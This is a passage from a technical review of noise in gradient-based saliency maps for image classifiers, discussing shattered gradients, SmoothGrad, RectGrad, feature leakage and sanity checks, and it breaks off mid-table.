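Balduzzi and colleagues investigated why very deep networks are hard to train by studying how similar the gradients are at different inputs. Their simplest network takes one number and returns one number, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the plot resembled brown noise, which is a running total of random steps, so neighbouring values are close together. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours.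 They call such gradients shattered.

We can explain this change by counting paths through the network. The derivative of the output with respect to a unit is a sum over all paths from that unit to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active, and zero otherwise. When the weights are random with mean zero, different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends only on how many paths are active at both.

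Suppose each layer has $N$ units and each weight has variance $2/N$, a common choice. For one input, about half of the units are on, so each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by $\frac{N}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{N} = 1$. If units turn on independently for two inputs, about a quarter are on for both, and each layer multiplies the covariance between the two gradients by $\frac{N}{4} \cdot \frac{2}{N} = \frac{1}{2}$. The correlation between the gradients after $L$ layers is therefore $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

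A residual network adds each layer's input to its output, so a path can bypass the layer. The bypass is open for every input and adds 1 to both factors. The variance then grows by a factor of 2 per layer and the covariance by 3/2, so the correlation after $L$ layers is $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.06 for ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly if the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of images, and scales what each layer adds by a factor $\beta$. It is then roughly proportional to $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. For a 100-layer residual network, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and 0.1 if $\beta$ is 1.

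This study measures the correlation between gradients at different inputs, not the scatter a viewer sees between pixels of one map, although papers on saliency maps often cite it to explain noisy maps. The one-number network has no pixels. When Balduzzi and colleagues repeated the analysis on CIFAR-10 photographs with convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, they still compared gradients across the images in a batch. They found that the similarities faded with depth in plain networks and survived in residual ones.

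Their analysis also applies only to networks before training. They expect shattering to decrease during training and call its effect on training an open problem. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) cite the study in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* and write that training itself creates the irregularity, but a result about untrained networks cannot support that claim.

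The coin-flip assumption limits the result further. It may suit two unrelated photographs, but two nearly identical ones activate nearly the same units. If a fraction $p$ of the units active for one image are also active for the other, the same count gives a correlation of $p^L$. With 50 layers, that is about 0.6 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.005 when $p$ is 0.9. So in a deep plain network, a change in a modest share of the active units could be enough to make two maps nearly uncorrelated, but the theorem does not establish how many units change when a photograph changes slightly.

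### Saturation

A gradient can also mislead because it hardly changes. If the logit has levelled off, an important feature may have a derivative near zero, as $x_1$ does in the function above once it exceeds $x_2$. Smilkov and colleagues describe such a feature as having a strong effect globally but a small derivative locally. This is usually called saturation.

Saturation is common when an input contains more evidence than the prediction requires. For example, suppose a network computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ could represent a cat's left and right ears. Either ear alone brings the output to 1. With both present, at $(1, 1)$, the gradient is zero, so gradient-times-input gives $(0, 0)$. Measuring the exact effect of removing each coordinate on its own also gives $(0, 0)$, because the output stays at 1 until both are removed. The Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5)$,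 since each coordinate contributes 1 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit makes saturation worse. The derivative of a label's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1 - p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so a confident prediction shrinks the values across the whole map.

Saturation lowers the scores of pixels that matter without raising the scores of those that don't. It can still make a map look noisier, because a heat map scales its colours to the remaining scores. Averaging gradients along a path from a baseline, as integrated gradients does, recovers some of the lost attribution.

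### Patterns from pooling and striding

Some of the fine-grained noise in gradient maps comes from max-pooling, which shrinks a layer's output by dividing it into small blocks, often two by two, and keeping only the largest value in each. On the backward pass, the position of the largest value gets the block's whole gradient, and the others get zero. Average-pooling would divide the gradient equally among all positions in the block.

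A strided layer shrinks the image by moving its filter two or more positions at a time. If the filter is three positions wide and moves by two, two placements of the filter cover every second position, and only one covers each position in between. The gradient at a position sums over the placements that cover it, so the gradient tends to alternate from one position to the next even when the image is uniform.

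In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured these patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits a map into waves of different frequencies, the highest of which capture changes from one pixel to the next. Averaged over 1,000 images, maps from gradient methods had more power at high frequencies than maps from methods that only alter the input and record the output, such as RISE. When they followed the gradient back through a ResNet50, the high-frequency share jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced it. At least part of the noise therefore comes from the architecture rather than from what the network has learned.

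Max-pooling can't be the only cause. Muzellec and colleagues report consistent results for two other networks, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, whose standard versions shrink the image by striding instead.

If the grain is an artefact, filtering it out should not lose information about the network. To test this, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict how the output would change when they altered the image slightly. Removing the gradient's high frequencies barely changed the prediction error, while replacing the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy or random numbers increased it.

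This shows that the fine pattern contributes little to the response to the changes they tried, but not that the pattern is false. Let $h$ be the part of the gradient that the filter removes. Adding a small multiple $t$ of $h$ to the image changes the output by $t$ times the squared length of $h$, but the filtered gradient predicts no change. The network is therefore sensitive to $h$, though whether that matters depends on whether real images differ along $h$.

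Muzellec and colleagues turned the filter into a method called FORGrad. For each combination of network and saliency method, it picks the cut-off frequency that maximises the insertion score minus the deletion score on training images. They report that FORGrad improves every gradient method they tried on this measure, but some gain would be expected because the same measure selects the filter. Smooth maps, such as the fixed central blob that did well on insertion, may also have an advantage on this measure, because restoring pixels in connected patches gives the network more natural images than restoring scattered ones.

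### SmoothGrad

*SmoothGrad*, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k)$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the vector of derivatives of $f$ with respect to every coordinate, and each $\epsilon_k$ is an independent draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The reasoning is that if derivatives fluctuate sharply over small distances, a local average is more meaningful than the value at any single point.

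The method has two settings, the amount of noise and the number of noisy copies. With Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values best balanced the map's sharpness with preserving the image's structure, though the best level varied by image. More copies made the maps smoother, with little change beyond about 50. The team also found that training a network on noisy images made its maps cleaner, and that combining this training with the method gave the cleanest maps.

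Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images by eye and judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients or integrated gradients, with the largest effect when the object stood against a uniform background. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure against, and that the averaging might work for some other reason, for example because noise affects some textures more than others.

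One can nevertheless say exactly what the average computes. Define a smoothed model whose output at $x$ is the average logit over noisy copies of $x$:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \epsilon)\big], \qquad \nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

The second equation holds because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. The borders between linear regions don't affect this average, since a random copy lands on one with probability zero. With enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore approximates the gradient of $f_\sigma$, and $f_\sigma$ has no kinks even though $f$ has many.

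For the two-input function and $\sigma = 0.2$, the derivative of $f_\sigma$ with respect to $x_1$ is the probability that $x_1$ is below $x_2$ after noise is added to both. This probability is 0.64 at $(0.9, 1)$ and 0.36 at $(1.1, 1)$. Multiplying the averaged gradients by the inputs gives scores of $(0.57, 1.36)$ and $(0.40, 1.64)$. The first coordinate's score falls by 0.17 between the two inputs, compared with 0.9 without smoothing.

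If the gradient of $f$ is never longer than $G$, moving the image by a distance $d$ changes the averaged gradient by at most about $0.8\,Gd/\sigma$, so more noise gives more stable maps. But averaging does little to fix saturation unless the noise reaches the sloping part of the function. At $(2, 1)$ the probability of this is about 0.0002, so $x_1$ still gets almost no attribution.

### The objection that SmoothGrad does not smooth

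Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) reach an apparently opposite conclusion in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*. They expand SmoothGrad as a Taylor series. For a single coordinate, writing $g$ for the derivative of the output, the expansion is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x + \epsilon)\big] = g(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} g''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} g''''(x) + \dots$$

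The odd terms drop out because the noise is symmetric. Seo and colleagues interpret what remains as the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives. They find no smoothing term in it and conclude that SmoothGrad "does not make gradient of score function smooth".

The higher derivatives are the smoothing, however. Suppose that $g$ is a wave, $g(x) = \sin(kx)$. Differentiating it twice multiplies it by $-k^2$, so the series becomes

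$$\sin(kx) \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2 k^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^4 k^4}{8} - \dots \right) = e^{-\sigma^2 k^2 / 2} \sin(kx)$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$, a slow wave with $k = 1$ keeps 98% of its height, while a fast wave with $k = 20$ keeps 0.03%. The series therefore smooths by removing rapid fluctuations and leaving slow ones.

The formulas therefore agree, and the dispute is about what to call smooth. Seo and colleagues are right that the network's own gradient remains as jagged as before, but SmoothGrad returns the gradient of a different function, which is smooth. The same reasoning helps explain their second result, that VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of the mean, depends only on higher derivatives. The variance measures how much the gradient changes, so it is zero when the gradient is constant.

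The expansion also requires the function to have several derivatives everywhere the noise reaches, but a ReLU network isn't differentiable at the borders between its linear regions. Inside a region, all the higher derivatives of a logit are zero, so according to the series, SmoothGrad would change nothing. The actual change comes from noisy copies of the input that cross into other regions. Seo and colleagues concede in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, and reply that networks can approximate any smooth function. But a smooth function can closely match a network's values and still have very different derivatives. Seo and colleagues did not test the expansion numerically, because computing its terms for a real network is intractable.

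### Whose behaviour a smoothed map explains

If SmoothGrad returns the gradient of $f_\sigma$, its map explains $f_\sigma$ rather than the deployed network $f$. In the two-input example, the scores from the smoothed gradient at $(0.9, 1)$ add up to 1.94, which matches neither the output of $f$ (1.9) nor that of $f_\sigma$ (1.83).

The difference between the two functions on photographs depends partly on how the network responds to noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024), a variant of SmoothGrad, is motivated by the fact that many of these copies contain impossible pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ pushes a pixel of 0.95 above 1 about 37% of the time. *AdaptGrad* puts the out-of-range proportion in SmoothGrad as high as 12.62% and calls it "inherent noise". The evidence doesn't fully support that name, because the proportion of invalid samples doesn't show how much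 they alter the map.

Whether replacing $f$ with $f_\sigma$ matters depends on the map's purpose. If the goal is to learn which pixels a prediction depends on across a neighbourhood of similar images, $f_\sigma$ may be the better function to explain. But an auditor who wants to know why the network gave a particular photograph its label needs some evidence that $f$ and $f_\sigma$ depend on the same pixels.

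Myana and colleagues compared SmoothGrad, with 10% noise and 50 copies, to integrated gradients on six ImageNet classifiers, using the original networks to compute insertion and deletion scores. SmoothGrad did worse on both measures for all six networks. On ResNet101, for example, its insertion score was 0.18, against 0.40 for integrated gradients. SmoothGrad's maps overlapped more with the outlines of the labelled objects on all six, even though they were a poorer guide to the pixels the network needed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because integrated gradients also multiplies by the input and standard SmoothGrad does not.

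Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) generalise the concern in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that many methods get cleaner maps by explaining a smoother surrogate in place of the network, and call the resulting discrepancy the "explanation gap". They instead make the network itself smoother before training, replacing the ReLU with a version whose corner is rounded by averaging over Gaussian noise. A parameter $\beta$, unrelated to the one in residual networks, sets how sharp the corner is, and the function approaches the ordinary ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The plain gradient of such a network is less grainy and still explains the network that produced it. This doesn't help explain a model already in use, because the smoother network is a new model that may rely on different pixels.

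### From jumps between inputs to grain between pixels

Mehrpanah and colleagues also address the question that the shattered-gradients study leaves open, which is whether abrupt changes between inputs cause scatter within a single map. They measure grain by "expected frequency", which splits the map into waves and adds up the power at each frequency multiplied by the frequency:

$$\text{EF} = \int \omega \, S(\omega) \, d\omega$$

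where $S(\omega)$ is the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$. A map that changes slowly from pixel to pixel has a low value.

They trained networks that differed only in the sharpness of the ReLU's corner, using Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette at two resolutions, with ten random starts for each dataset. On average, sharper corners produced gradient maps with a higher expected frequency. This is more direct evidence than the shattered-gradients study provides, because they used trained networks and measured frequency across the pixels of single maps.

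They support the result with a theorem, stated informally in the main text, that sharp changes in a function go with high spatial frequencies in its gradient when neighbouring inputs are highly correlated, as pixels are. Intuitively, a unit that switches on adds its whole pattern of weights to the map at once. The proof considers a single training image and uses a linear approximation around a single sharp change, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem for networks of ordinary size.

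Mehrpanah and colleagues think the grain reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information to make predictions, while Muzellec and colleagues regard much the same grain as contamination. Their experiments are compatible, since both show that design choices, such as the corner of the ReLU or the type of pooling, change how grainy the gradient is. They don't settle whether the predictions depend on fine detail, because even an untrained network, which makes no useful predictions, has a grainy gradient. A more direct test would be to blur the photographs slightly and check whether a trained network's accuracy falls.

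### Measuring noise in a map

Myana and colleagues propose two measures of noise in a single map, which they adapt from methods for estimating the noise in photographs. The simpler one, LINV-C, passes a filter of three by three numbers over the map:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter returns zero where the map is flat or slopes evenly, and a large number where a pixel differs sharply from its surroundings. LINV-C averages the squared results, divides by 36 (the sum of the filter's squared entries) to estimate the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and reports $-\log_{10} \sigma^2$. Higher values mean less noise, and an increase of one unit means a tenfold decrease in variance. The other measure, LINV-P, estimates the variance from the part of small patches that a few common patterns do not account for.

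Other researchers have used entropy, which is high when a map spreads its scores evenly, or the Gini coefficient, which is high when a few pixels have most of the total. Myana and colleagues object that both measures depend only on the values in the map, not on where they occur. Shuffling the pixels turns any map into salt-and-pepper noise but leaves both measures unchanged. The number of pixels needed to reach half of the total score has the same defect.

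Suppose nine pixels have a score of 1 and all the others 0. The entropy, the Gini coefficient and the pixel count are the same whether the nine pixels form a solid square or lie far apart. But the squared filter results add up to 16 for the square, because they are nonzero only around its corners. When the pixels are far apart, each one contributes 36, for a total of 324. LINV-C would therefore estimate about 20 times as much noise variance in the scattered map.

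The argument about shuffling correctly rules out entropy and the Gini coefficient as measures of scatter, but it doesn't show that LINV is a good one. Multiplying every score by 0.1 leaves the pattern unchanged but raises LINV-C by 2, so a method can appear less noisy simply because its scores are smaller. This affects Myana and colleagues' main comparison. Their own method weights pixels by a softmax of the squared gradients along a path, and LINV rises steadily as they increase a setting that makes those weights more equal. A map with the same score everywhere would have no noise by this measure, even though it would contain no information. Myana and colleagues do warn that low noise alone does not make an explanation faithful.

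They defend LINV partly by showing that it agrees with stability tests, which measure how much a map changes under small random changes to the image. Across 36 combinations of network and method, LINV's rank correlation with two such tests was between 0.91 and 0.93, but neither test corrects for the size of the scores. With a third test that does, the correlation was about 0.5, and it fell to about 0.2 when they left out their own method. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the size of the scores. For example, on ResNet101 SmoothGrad was about five times as stable as integrated gradients on one of the uncorrected tests, but about three times less stable on the corrected one.

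Expected frequency has a similar weakness, because doubling every score multiplies it by four unless one first normalises the power. It also ignores position, so a map and its mirror image have the same expected frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure faithfulness by the difference in expected frequency between the original and the surrogate, but that difference could be zero even if the surrogate highlighted the wrong side of a photograph.

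Myana and colleagues criticise measures based on JPEG compression because these cannot distinguish random variation from legitimate fine detail. The same criticism applies to LINV. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Carter and colleagues suggest that a classifier's decision can depend on about fifty scattered pixels. If it does, a map that marked exactly those pixels would rank among the noisiest under LINV.

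## Noise from irrelevant features and from the input image itself

A gradient can change smoothly from one image to the next and still assign credit to pixels all over the image if the network passes on information from every part of it, whether or not that information helps predict the label. Multiplying the gradient by the input creates a separate problem, because the image is visible in the map even when the gradient is random.

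### The irrelevant-feature hypothesis

By 2019, researchers had built several saliency methods on the idea that jumping gradients or saturation make maps noisy. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) objected in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that nobody had rigorously tested either explanation, and proposed another. A ReLU passes on any positive value, whether or not it helps to tell a cat from a dog. A pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if a chain of active units connects it to the logit. If the background of a photograph activates units in every layer, its pixels will usually get nonzero gradients, even if they have little effect on the decision.

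In their first experiment, they replaced the upper-left 10 by 10 pixels of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values between 0 and 1, so those pixels were certain to be useless. A small convolutional network trained on these images reached a test accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for the same design trained on intact images. The gradient maps of test images still had nonzero values in that corner.

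In the second experiment, they compared the object with the background in 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class. They marked the object's pixels, then gradually blanked out activations in the intermediate layers, in random order, either on the object or on the background. After each step they recorded the class's logit minus the largest logit among the other nine classes. Averaged over 50 random orders, this margin fell more when they blanked out the object. Yet the layers' activations looked much alike in the two areas, and the network kept or dropped background features about as often as object features.

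The hypothesis depends on both findings, but the second is weaker because Kim and colleagues judged the activations by eye and left counting them to future work. They did measure the margins, but these show only that the background matters less than the object on average, so it may still matter.

Kim and colleagues also traced gradients backwards through Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. Near the output, irrelevant regions had relatively small gradients. Each earlier layer multiplies the gradient again, and they report that the background noise grew exponentially on the way to the input. The object's gradients pass through the same layers, and a heat map scales its colours to the largest values, so the map gets noisier only if the background gradients grow faster than the object's. Their example images suggest that this happens, but their argument does not explain why.

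### RectGrad

If irrelevant features slip through on the forward pass, one remedy is to block them on the backward pass. Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ in some layer, and let $R_i$ be the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R_i$ through the ReLU whenever $a_i > 0$. RectGrad, short for Rectified Gradient, passes it on only if

$$a_i R_i > \tau$$

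where $\tau$ is a chosen percentile of these products in the layer. At the input, RectGrad multiplies what remains by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

Kim and colleagues use a small example to explain why they multiply gradient by activation. Suppose the output is $a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$ and the activations are $(3, 2, 1, 0)$. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so selecting the unit with the largest product keeps the second, which raises the output most. Ranking by activation alone would keep the first unit, and ranking by gradient alone would keep the fourth, which is off and contributes nothing.

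The percentile determines what the map shows. On photographs of a cabbage butterfly, settings between 80 and 90 highlighted the butterfly and nearby flowers or grass, while settings above 95 highlighted the spots on its wings. The map changed little between 20 and 80, probably because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero. Kim and colleagues used 98 for their comparisons, but this value does not follow from the derivation. A user checking whether the grass mattered would reach different conclusions at 85 and 98.

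In the corner-patch test, RectGrad and DeepLIFT assigned little attribution to the patch, while the other methods assigned more. RectGrad also assigned the least attribution to the background, and its maps had the smallest differences between neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues removed low scores from the competing maps for these comparisons, so RectGrad's advantage doesn't come merely from leaving more pixels blank.

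They then retrained networks on CIFAR-10 images without the top-ranked pixels (ROAR) or without the bottom-ranked ones (KAR, "keep and retrain"). The table gives a summary score for each test over several removal levels, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
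| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The plain gradient does no better than chance. RectGrad beats gradient-times-input by only 0.0023 on ROAR, and each point comes from just three retrained networks, so the difference may not be real. Its lead on KAR is much larger, which suggests that RectGrad is good at finding pixels that can be discarded. However, both results describe the retrained networks, not the network that produced the map.

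Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, found a case where RectGrad fails completely. They pasted a black square onto 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a small network to detect it, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. RectGrad gave every pixel inside the square, the only relevant feature, a score of zero because its last step multiplies by the pixel value and black is zero. When Brocki and Chung dropped that step, the saliency map highlighted the square.

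### Whether the noise is truthful

Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision. Kim and colleagues offer the corner patch as evidence that maps can be inaccurate, though they add that it doesn't show that all noise is irrelevant. But a network can still be sensitive to a pixel that is useless for predicting the label.

Consider a model that computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$, where $x_2$ is a corner pixel with the value 0.5 in every training image. The training data constrain $w_2$ and $b$ only through the total $0.5w_2 + b$, so $w_2 = 0, b = 1$ and $w_2 = 2, b = 0$ fit equally well. If $w_2$ starts at a random value, nothing drives it to zero unless the training penalises large weights. Suppose it ends at 2. The gradient map then shows 2 for the corner pixel, which is correct, because raising the pixel by 0.1 would raise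 the output by 0.2.

Kim and colleagues put the same random patch in the corner of every image when they measured how much credit each method gave it, so training did little to make their network ignore the patch. One could check whether the map is right by changing the patch and watching the logits. The gradient's prediction is correct by definition for small enough changes, but it may not be for a large change, such as turning the corner black.

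The plain gradient therefore accurately measures sensitivity to small changes, and the patch experiment can't refute that. The experiment does refute the inference that the network found evidence for the label wherever the map is bright. RectGrad's near-zero scores are an improvement for someone who reads the map as showing such evidence, but a mistake for someone checking whether a smudge in the corner could change the prediction.

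### Gradients that show where a feature could be

Useless pixels can also get large gradients when their values do vary during training. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the assumption that input coordinates with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They trained one network on images that kept only a fraction of the pixels, those with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only the same fraction with the smallest gradients. They then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average. A negative difference means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful.

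Shah and colleagues ran this test on four image collections. The gradients of ordinary networks satisfied the assumption on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, but violated it badly on some of the others. The gradients of networks trained to resist adversarial changes satisfied it reasonably well. The researchers acknowledge that retraining cannot test the assumption conclusively, because nobody knows which features the original network had learned.

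Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals that is the same for every class. The gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to "feature leakage", in which one image's map highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They also prove that leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer, on a simplified version of the data.

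A linear model shows how leakage can arise. Let each block have two pixels, where $(1, 0)$ is one digit, $(0, 1)$ is the other, and $(1, 1)$ is the empty pattern. The model multiplies the left pixel of each block by 3 and the right pixel by −3, and adds everything up. It classifies every image correctly, giving 3 for the first digit and −3 for the second wherever the digit is. For an image with the first digit on top, the scores are:

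| | Top block (digit) | Bottom block (empty pattern) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient | (3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| Gradient-times-input | (3, 0) | (3, −3) |

The gradient is the same in both blocks because the model has to detect a digit in either one. Multiplying by the input doesn't help, because the empty pattern's two pixels get scores of 3 and −3. These sum to zero, but a heat map of absolute values would make the pattern look more important than the digit. Shapley values with a zero fill-in are the same as gradient-times-input here because the model is linear.

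Each of these scores is correct. For example, setting the left pixel of the empty pattern to zero would lower the output by 3. But the scores cancel, and a viewer who looks at pixels one at a time can't easily see that. This kind of noise would remain even if the gradient had no jumps and the calculation were exact.

### Adversarially trained networks

In adversarial training, each step first looks for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. Suppose the change to each coordinate can be at most $\epsilon$. As long as no ReLU switches, the most it can lower a logit is

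$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Every nonzero gradient on a useless pixel adds to this sum. In the example with the constant corner pixel, ordinary training did not constrain $w_2$, but adversarial training penalizes its magnitude. This helps explain why adversarially trained networks have cleaner maps. It also fits the view that at least some of the noise in ordinary maps reflects the network's real sensitivity, since the noise goes away when training removes the sensitivity.

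In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini coefficient of the plain gradient map from 0.49 to 0.68, meaning the scores became more concentrated, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 80.5%. On Imagenette, it raised the coefficient only from 0.51 to 0.53 and lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%.

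The hardened networks' maps also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images. But they did worse on all three collections by another measure, relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. A high value means that the map changes a lot while the output barely changes. Bhusal and colleagues interpret the result as a hidden drawback of adversarial training. Part of it may be arithmetic, however, because adversarial training aims to make the change in the logits small, and dividing by a smaller number gives a higher value.

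To fix this, they blur the activations after the first block of layers during adversarial training. Blurring recovered some of the lost stability on every dataset and kept the maps concentrated, but accuracy on Imagenette fell further, to 66.6%.

They also showed plain gradient maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, and asked whether the map made them trust the classification. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for hardened ones and 3.14 for hardened ones with blurring. The cleaner maps made people trust the hardened networks more, even though those networks were right about ten percentage points less often on the test images, which came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

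A hardened network, like the smoother networks of Mehrpanah and colleagues, is a new model, so its clean map doesn't prove that the ordinary network's scattered map was wrong.

### What multiplying by the input adds

Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the image, so its maps contain the gradient's noise and the image's own pattern. If two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.1, and each gets a random gradient from the same bell curve centred on zero, the brighter pixel gets the larger absolute score about 93% of the time, even though the gradients contain no information. A pixel with the value zero always scores zero. A map of absolute values therefore looks like the image whatever the network has learned. The signs still depend on the gradient, and two random gradients give a pixel's score the same sign only half the time.

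Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, confirmed the effect on ImageNet photographs by multiplying each one by different random vectors. The image dominated the product even when the random vectors changed drastically. They conclude that gradient-times-input could be returning mostly the input whenever the gradients are noisy.

RectGrad has a blind spot for whatever colour the preprocessing maps to zero, which is not always black. Brocki and Chung point out that many ImageNet classifiers rescale pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5, which puts the blind spot at mid-grey. In their examples, RectGrad then suppressed the plumage of great grey owls.

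One can therefore change a map without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a model computes $2x_1 + x_2$ on pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For a black pixel next to a white one, the output is 1 and the gradient-times-input scores are $(0, 1)$. If we subtract 0.5 from every pixel value and have the model compute $2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5$ instead, its output for every image and its gradient stay the same. But the two pixels now have the values −0.5 and 0.5, so the scores are $(-1, 0.5)$. The black pixel's score was zero and is now the larger of the two in absolute value. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and others as evidence that people can manipulate saliency maps in unintended ways, and this kind of shift is one way to do so.

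The two maps differ because the first compares each pixel with black and the second compares it with mid-grey. Integrated gradients avoids this discrepancy if the baseline shifts along with the data, because it multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. But it still assigns zero to any pixel that matches the baseline colour. Removing the multiplication, as Brocki and Chung recommend, fixes this, but the result then measures sensitivity and no longer estimates how much each pixel contributed.

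### Randomisation tests

A map that mostly reproduces the image should change little when the network is damaged. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. A method whose map stays the same in either test can't help with debugging, because the map doesn't depend on what the network learned.

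Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. For gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the signs were kept. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed rankings dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. One would expect this if the image determines the size of each score and the gradient determines its sign.

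Passing the test is weak evidence of quality. Binder and colleagues (2022) show that maps made of random noise easily score highly in tests that randomise the network from the top down, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Such tests therefore favour maps with noise from shattered gradients. For example, when the linear model discussed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* has random weights, its plain gradient is white noise, which passes, and its integrated-gradients map is a noisy copy of the image.

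Failing the test may also be weak evidence. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the result. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only one digit. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, but a random network's map may highlight it too because there is nothing else in the image. Similar maps from the two networks then reveal little about the method. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object.

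Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the correct saliency map differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained networks' maps highlighted the right object.

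This shows that guided backpropagation can be sensitive to the model. The result is less reassuring for ordinary photographs, where the original tests found that the map could not be used to tell a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also tested only plain gradients and guided backpropagation. Gradient-times-input multiplies by the image, so a better choice of task could make the image's influence on the map less misleading but could not remove it.

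### Competition for pixels

Gupta and Arora try to filter out the input image by comparing the maps of different labels. They computed gradient-times-input maps of a handwritten 3 for several digit labels. The 3 was visible in all of the maps, and many pixels that looked irrelevant had positive scores for every label.

There is good reason to discount a pixel that adds the same amount to every logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the pixel has no effect on the probabilities. But a method that explains one logit at a time still gives the pixel full credit.

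Their rule makes the labels compete. The chosen label keeps a pixel with a positive score only if no other label gives it a higher one, and keeps a pixel with a negative score only if no other label gives it a lower one. All other pixels become zero. The summation property justifies comparing scores across labels, since each score is then a share of that label's logit. Here is an invented example with four pixels and three labels:

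| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for "3" | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 6 |
| Scores for "5" | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Scores for "7" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
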